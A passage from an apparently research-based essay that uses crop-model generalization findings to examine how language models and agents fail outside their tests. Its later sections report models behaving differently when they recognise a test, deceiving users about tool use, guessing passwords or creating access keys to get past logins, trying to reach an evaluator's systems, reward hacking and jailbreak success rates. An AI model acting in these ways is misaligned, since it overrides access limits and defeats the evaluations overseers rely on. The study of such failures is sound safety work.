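Any model does worse when it has to be right 16 times in a row, so the drop from the first column to the second is not by itself a sign of hidden weak spots. If Gemini 4 Neon's errors were spread evenly over all questions, it would pass only 0.968¹⁶ = 59% of the families. It passed 85.8%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions, and it is almost perfectly reliable on the rest. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts.

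Differences between kinds of task are more like the differences between wheat sessions. Gemini 4 Hydrogen was nearly twice as reliable on maths as on vision. Errors in visual perception accounted for about 73% of wrong answers across the models, and longer reasoning hardly helped with them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its stricter score rose by 42 points on maths and by 3 on vision.

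These figures come from questions the team selected because at least one model had failed them, so everyday questions would give higher scores. Four people tried each original question once, and 90.8% of their answers to the questions in the final set were correct. No person answered a question 16 times, so the 85.8% does not show that models are less consistent than people.

The weak spots may also be temporary. GPT-6.2 Astra scored at least 88.9% on every kind of task, and Claude Fable's vision score rose from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2. A model's average score becomes less misleading as its worst category improves.

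Kelly and colleagues sorted their questions by skill, so their results cannot show whether a model is less reliable in one language, for one group of users or in one kind of workplace. Grouping questions in those ways would be closer to grouping wheat images by session.

The agent experiment shows that an average gain can hide a large loss in one environment. After training in BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.8 points on average over the five environments, but its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues traced the drop to the agent's dependence on the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step, which other environments do not provide.

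### When models share their mistakes

Wheat detectors with different designs did badly on roughly the same sessions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
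|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, design and size where they knew them. The comparison with random choice exaggerates the effect somewhat because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who got these questions wrong would probably agree more often than chance too.

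*Humanity's First Exam* provides evidence that models tend to fail the same questions, which can happen even when they choose different wrong answers. Its questions come in families of four that need the same skill. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest question received 61% of the failed attempts, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on random questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions accounted for only 11 failed attempts in total.

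Across 19 kinds of task, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, but they easily counted objects and read text in images, which were hard for the models. A tester who picks difficult cases by intuition may therefore miss the cases on which most models fail.

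Shared errors limit what a user can gain by asking several models. If 15 models each had an 80% chance of being right and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took the majority answer of 15 models, which was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

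On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. This is the best evidence that models differ in which questions they get wrong, but it is of little practical use unless the user can tell which model to trust on each question.

Shared errors also affect tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grader without an answer key overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. Kelly and colleagues gave their grader model a reference answer for every question, which removes most of this problem.

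The same study simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had chosen at random. The simulation measures how much the models agree, and only part of that agreement is shared error, since any competent recruiter would reject an unqualified applicant.

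### Testing on real conversations

In the weed study, training on 25 labelled tiles from a new soybean field helped far more than two elaborate methods that used unlabelled images. Users of a language model can use local data by putting examples in the prompt, training the model further, or testing it on a sample of real work.

The evidence on prompts is weak. Adding notes on earlier mistakes to a vision-language model's prompts about plants produced small gains, mostly on the diseases the notes covered.

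Further training works. In the agent study, Xi and colleagues took an agent trained in WebShop and continued its training in TextCraft. It scored 82.5 there, compared with 80.9 for an agent trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score hardly changed (86.5 before and 86.3 after). They used the full set of training tasks in each environment, so they did not find out whether a small number would have been enough.

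Testing on real use has the best evidence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method they tried at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. It has four steps:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
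3. Have another model check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After the release, measure the same shares in real conversations with the new model.

The usual alternative is to test with prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared the two approaches on behaviours whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while those prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. The sample of ordinary conversations also needed no separate test for each behaviour.

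Recent data from the same service also produced better forecasts than older public data. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. A crop researcher would expect this, since photographs taken in a field last month are a better guide to that field than photographs from another country.

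But the simulation had no clear advantage over assuming that every kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model, a forecast that needs no data from the new one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better on only 11 of 20 behaviours, and a prespecified test found no overall improvement. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but on only 3 of the 9 that stayed about the same, and a developer does not know beforehand which behaviours will change.

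The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues used a control similar to the one in WILDS. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own period and from the previous model's period. The model and the simulation stayed the same, so any difference came from a change in what users asked. That change accounted for errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, including how the model's tools worked. These differences should be easier to correct than a change in users.

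Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so their forecasts provide little evidence about workplace use. Their method also relies on a very large sample of conversations that only the developer has. The study supports the crop finding that relevant data matter more than clever test design, but not the finding that a handful of examples is enough.

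### More environments, or better-chosen ones

Kamangir and colleagues advised cowpea breeders to photograph more sites rather than more genotypes, but nobody had compared the two at equal cost. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, made such a comparison for language model agents. They increased one kind of training data at a time and fitted the curve

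L = K × D^(−α) + L∞.

Here L is the negative logarithm of the agent's success rate on unfamiliar tests, D is the amount of that kind of data, and L∞ is the loss that remains however much of this data is added. Each doubling of D removes a share 1 − 2^(−α) of the avoidable loss, shown in the last column below, so doubling helps more when the exponent α is larger.

| What the researchers increased | Exponent α | Avoidable loss removed by doubling |
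|---|---|---|
| Different worlds (code repositories, apps or websites) | 0.44 | 26% |
| Different tools or rules within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Different tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15 to 17% |
| Repeated attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| New content only, such as another problem in a familiar repository | 0.07 | 5% |

In a more direct test, the researchers kept the number of environments and the amount of computation fixed. The agent solved 18.0% of tasks in unfamiliar repositories when all 64 coding environments were variants of one repository, and 26.1% when they were eight variants each of eight repositories. FoMo4Wheat's image collection would allow a similar experiment.

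Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* that adding environments does not always help. They assembled 200 environments that require an agent to understand images, and trained vision-language models on different subsets using the same amount of computation. The table shows the models' scores on single-step and multi-step tasks in environments they were not trained on.

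| Training environments | 4-billion model, one step | 4-billion model, several steps | 8-billion model, one step | 8-billion model, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30, drawn at random from each category | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30, selected | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

To select the 30, the researchers broke down agents' attempts in each environment into abilities, such as identifying the target position. They then added environments one by one, favouring those that required new abilities. An environment lost points if it resembled one already selected or if its training updates pulled the model in the opposite direction. Without the check for opposing updates, nearly all the advantage over the untrained model disappeared.

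The two studies may disagree because Zhu and colleagues used images, while He and colleagues used models that process only text. Zhu and colleagues also converted a set of environments into text and compared one model trained on the whole mixture with separate models for each environment. Mixing lowered the average score by 10.7% with images but by only 1.3% with text. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed amount of computation may also have left too little training for each of the 200 environments. But that can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues still saw gains when they spread the same amount of training over 32 times as many environments.

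Smaller studies mostly find that broader training helps, but not by much. *Forge* (2026) trained a model on optimization problems and reports that it scored 53.6 on unfamiliar tests after training on ten kinds of problem and 53.0 after training on three. This difference is too small to support the paper's claim that diversity drives generalization. In *EnvFactory* (2026), agents improved more when the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 than when it rose from 75 to 85. The paper interprets this as diminishing returns, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten.

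The kind of environment may matter as much as the number. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, transferred well even to a realistic science environment. It suggests that environments requiring a lot of perception and planning transfer best, though it calls this evidence indicative because it covers few environments. The kind of data matters for crops too, and adding data can do harm, as when images from mainland France outnumbered those from the tropics.

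### What to hold out when nobody recorded a session

Language model data rarely come with a record like that of the wheat sessions, but He and colleagues' exponents suggest how to choose a substitute. Training a coding agent on another problem from a familiar repository improved its performance on new repositories only a little, much as another photograph from a familiar field adds little that carries over to new fields. Adding a new repository helped a lot. Evaluations should therefore hold out whole repositories for coding agents and whole websites for web agents, both of which are easy to identify from the data.

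Conversations can be split by date, even though they can't be split by repository. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) shows why the date matters, although it studies a small model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. The model scored more than 20 points higher on data from its training period than on data from later days. The team now compares versions only on the same held-out day and ignores differences of one or two points. For chatbots, Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, so a test based on a single week could easily mislead.

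The user or the organization would often be a better unit, since one company's requests probably resemble each other more than they resemble another company's. Privacy rules make this difficult. Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers before their analysis, so they could not hold out some users or average by user. They also drew messages at random, which gives heavy users more weight, just as averaging over images gave more weight to the largest wheat site. Replacing each account identifier with a random number would keep each user's messages grouped, but it would protect privacy less than removing the identifiers.

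For hand-written tests, Kelly and colleagues treat the family of four questions as the unit. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in the family, with a within-family correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. By the standard correction for grouped data, the 544 questions are worth

544 / (1 + 3 × 0.09) = 428

independent questions at the low end of that range and 340 at the high end. Families therefore show how much a model depends on the details of a question, but they are too loosely connected to stand in for places.

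When the data contain no useful record of groups, a developer can try to construct them from the content. OpenAI uses models to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour was the cause, and cluster the cases into themes. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but it can't show how common they are within a group, because the clusters contain only conversations with a suspected problem. To measure that, the developer would have to group conversations by topic, language or type of request before scoring them, and then hold out whole groups.

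## Which failures of general-purpose models can crop data not show?

Crop data can't show failures that depend on a model's own earlier actions, on people adapting to the model, or on the model recognizing a test. In one benchmark of related software bugs, agents fixed 58.9% when the earlier fixes in the code were correct, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. One recent model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. Agents can also pursue the wrong goal skilfully. Developers disclose little about their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a setting is new to a model. Most everyday failures are probably plain errors like those of crop models, but nobody has measured the proportion.

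### Mistakes that change the next task

Wheat detection data can't show how a model's mistakes affect its later work. If a detector misses ten heads in one photograph, the next photograph is unaffected, but an agent that makes a bad edit to a program has to make its next repair in the damaged program.

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Most chains have three bugs, which affect overlapping parts of the code. In one condition, agents started each bug from code that already contained the correct fixes for the earlier ones. In the other, they started from the code their own earlier attempts had produced. Both conditions used the same bugs, so the first controls for difficulty, as local training did in WILDS. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed by three of the seven models.

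| Model | Earlier fixes | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | correct | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | its own | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | correct | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | its own | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | correct | 44.3 | 48.8 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | its own | 44.7 | 24.7 | 15.1 |

The later bugs were not inherently harder, since success rose along the chain when the earlier fixes were correct. Letting the agents keep the record of their earlier work barely helped (36.9% versus 36.5%).

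Jin and colleagues also examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. That share is probably a little high. Agents don't solve the same bug every time, so some of the 318 failures may be due to chance. Some later tests also check requirements that the earlier bug reports never mentioned and no engineer could have known about.

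Starting from their own code hurt agents mostly in chains where something had already gone wrong. They fixed every bug in 17.0% of chains when they started from their own code, compared with 20.0% when they started from correct code. The difference is small because an agent that has made no mistakes inherits sound code.

Long tasks fail more often even when mistakes do no later damage. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that makes each of four separate repairs correctly 80% of the time. It will complete all four only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. If it actually completes them 10% of the time, something besides length is at work. Peng and colleagues measure the difference as

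ln(predicted success / actual success) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41.

A value of 0 means that the success rates on the short stages fully predict the result on the long task.

The value can also be negative. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents make sequences of dependent calls to software services. They completed 74.4% of the 20-step chains, while their success on single steps predicted 41.4%, which gives ln(41.4 / 74.4) = −0.59. Part of this gap comes from the grading, which skipped earlier steps that later ones did not depend on. Still, errors don't always compound, so the coding result shouldn't be treated as a general law.

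Agents also stop early, which a detector run on a folder of images does not do. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), the average share of goals completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8% as the workload grew. Failing agents increasingly submitted work with much of it undone and plenty of tool calls left.

The task length at which agents begin to fail keeps increasing. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a 2025 study by the evaluation organization METR found that agents almost always succeeded on tasks that take skilled people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take them over four hours. The task length at which models succeeded half the time had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would have grown about eightfold by the end of 2026, so the four-hour figure is now out of date.

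### Users and attackers who adapt

Crop data cannot show how people change their use of a model as they learn what it is bad at, because plants do not react to a detector. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) followed blind people who used agents to operate desktop programs. After the agent failed at advanced formatting in Microsoft Word, some of them stopped giving it similar tasks in OneNote. Others never trusted it with banking or passwords. The measured success rates therefore cover only the tasks that people still chose to give the agent.

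Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of simple tasks and 20% of formatting tasks, and users ask for equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 50%. If users give up on formatting tasks, the rate rises to 80% even though the agent hasn't changed. A developer who tracked only this rate would think the product had improved.

Attackers look for the inputs that make a model fail. If one wording in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a person who tries a single wording will almost never find it, but a program that tries 10,000 random wordings has a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 63% chance. A model's average performance on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to its security, so testers measure how long a determined attacker needs to succeed. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a general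 way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they could still bypass every system they tested.

Changes in ordinary use may matter less, since they caused only modest errors in Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT forecasts. That study did not examine attackers.

### Models that recognize a test

Nothing in a wheat detector's training would lead it to treat test photographs differently from a farmer's. Language models might treat tests differently, because they learn from text that describes AI evaluations and a grader scores their work during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that in most long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned.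 At the end, it did so in about 5% of episodes in environments that train alignment and harmlessness. Anthropic thinks that most such cases involved no cheating.

A later system card, for Mythos 5.2, came closer to measuring the problem. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of safety tests, and a judge model scored the evidence. According to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the model internally treated the situation as a test in 43% of the transcripts, and this shaped a concrete choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour, in either direction. Without one, readers can't correct the test results for it.

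How often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

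Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies on both sides. One found that voiced awareness had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight models, while others found that reasoning about a test reduced covert actions or increased refusals. A small experiment suggests the effect may be changing in newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

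| Model | Took the shortcut, original prompt | Took the shortcut, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work, and the task was an obvious trap. But the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and it shows how a test could give the wrong answer. Suppose a model takes shortcuts 34% of the time when it does not recognize a test and 7% when it does, and that it recognizes half of its tests. The measured rate would be

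0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 7% = 20.5%,

while the rate in real use would be 34%. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of 20.5%. In the wheat data, by contrast, more held-out sessions bring the estimate of the average drop closer to the truth. Tests built from real conversations, like those of Williams and colleagues, should give a model fewer clues.

### Skilled at the wrong goal

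Crop data cannot show goal misgeneralization, in which an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong ...". Langosco and colleagues named this failure in 2022, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes their description. A wheat detector that finds fewer heads when moved from Europe to Arizona has lost some of its capability.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes the researchers' best-known experiment, which used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent crosses an obstacle course to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still got past the obstacles but ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so no training score could have distinguished them. In another test, an agent trained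 in mazes with cheese in the upper-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the cause of goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, which is familiar from the plant disease photos. A disease classifier that relies on the background only outputs a wrong label, but an agent with the wrong goal keeps acting. Crop benchmarks measure what *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls capability misgeneralization, where a system becomes less competent.

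Language models can also learn such substitutes. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, and the model learned to choose answers by their position instead of by whether they were correct.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, a commercial model, describes a small fraction of computer-use training tasks in which the model reached a login screen without a password. Training rewarded it for guessing common passwords or, in extreme cases, for creating new access keys to get around the login. Anthropic then built new tasks with the same obstacle. Every Claude model it tested looked for or guessed credentials in all of them, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in about 20%. Anthropic later concluded that around half of its computer-use environments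 rewarded or allowed such tricks, and it temporarily removed those environments from future training.

This case doesn't exactly match CoinRun, where the coin was the right reward, because these training tasks rewarded behaviour that Anthropic did not want. The 100% rate was also measured at a login screen without a password, which most office tasks never involve. But the skill and the unwanted aim both carried over to new tasks, and a score based on task completion would have counted a correct guess as a success.

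AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a model that kept trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, which the institute had misconfigured so that nobody could solve it. The model eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A security alert exposed the attempt, which did no damage.

### When nobody can say what is new

Koh and colleagues could call the Arizona sessions new because they knew which 18 sessions were in the training set. Users of a general-purpose model don't have a list of its training data. Anthropic describes the training data of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet data, public and private datasets and text generated by other models. A hospital or law firm can't tell from that description whether the training data included its kind of document.

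The card does give June 2026 as the date after which the model should know nothing from its training. Material written later, such as a July report of a bug in a well-known program, has new content but may still be similar in kind to the training data.

This uncertainty affects even careful tests of unfamiliar software. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same tasks in different Android apps, such as setting an alarm in several clock apps. People could finish every task in every app with the six actions available to the agents. Agents that worked from instructions alone succeeded 38.7% of the time in the 11 apps of an older public benchmark and 27.3% of the time in 41 other apps. The 11.4-point drop could be because developers had trained their agents on the older benchmark, or because the other apps are harder to use. The 41 apps are new to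 the benchmark, but some agents may have trained on screenshots of them.

Comparing the same task under two conditions avoids part of the problem. The ChainSWE bugs come from public projects, so the models may have trained on the real fixes. But a memorized fix would help in both conditions, so it can't easily explain why agents did so much worse on their own code.

### How many failures are plain errors?

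Many failures in everyday use still resemble those of a wheat detector in a new field. In the Android tests, success fell for all 13 agents and varied widely among apps offering the same function. Giving agents a list of the steps changed success by only about 3 points, up or down depending on the kind of app. The agents mostly had trouble locating the controls, a problem similar to a detector failing to find wheat heads under different light.

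Anthropic's monitoring also suggests that the stranger failures are rare. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions that Anthropic monitored, always in pursuit of some version of the user's goal. In training, its final report clearly contradicted its actions in 0.18% of episodes, and cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of a large family of coding episodes. Attempts to cheat were far more common. In one set of environments, a classifier flagged about 20% of episodes because the model had looked for answers or hidden tests outside the task materials. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on what a researcher counts as a failure.

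Nobody has yet sorted a random sample of real failures by cause. Tran and colleagues came closest for phone agents. A model labelled 4,529 failed runs with causes such as bad planning or failure to find the right control, and people checked 559 runs. But none of the six labels was for a wrong goal. A fuller study would draw failed tasks from real use and do the following for each:

- rerun it from a corrected starting point, as Jin and colleagues did, to see whether earlier mistakes caused the failure
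- repeat it in a familiar setting, to see whether the new setting caused it
- have a person read the log and judge whether the agent was competently pursuing something the user had not asked for

The sample should also include tasks that users have stopped delegating, or it would miss the failures that made them stop. It would have to be large, because if 1% of failures involved a wrong goal, 1,000 failures would contain about ten of them, and chance could make that anywhere from about 4 to 16.

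The study should also record how much time each failure wastes. For example, 990 plain errors that each waste ten minutes add up to 165 hours, about the same as the 160 hours lost if ten agents each destroy two eight-hour days of work.
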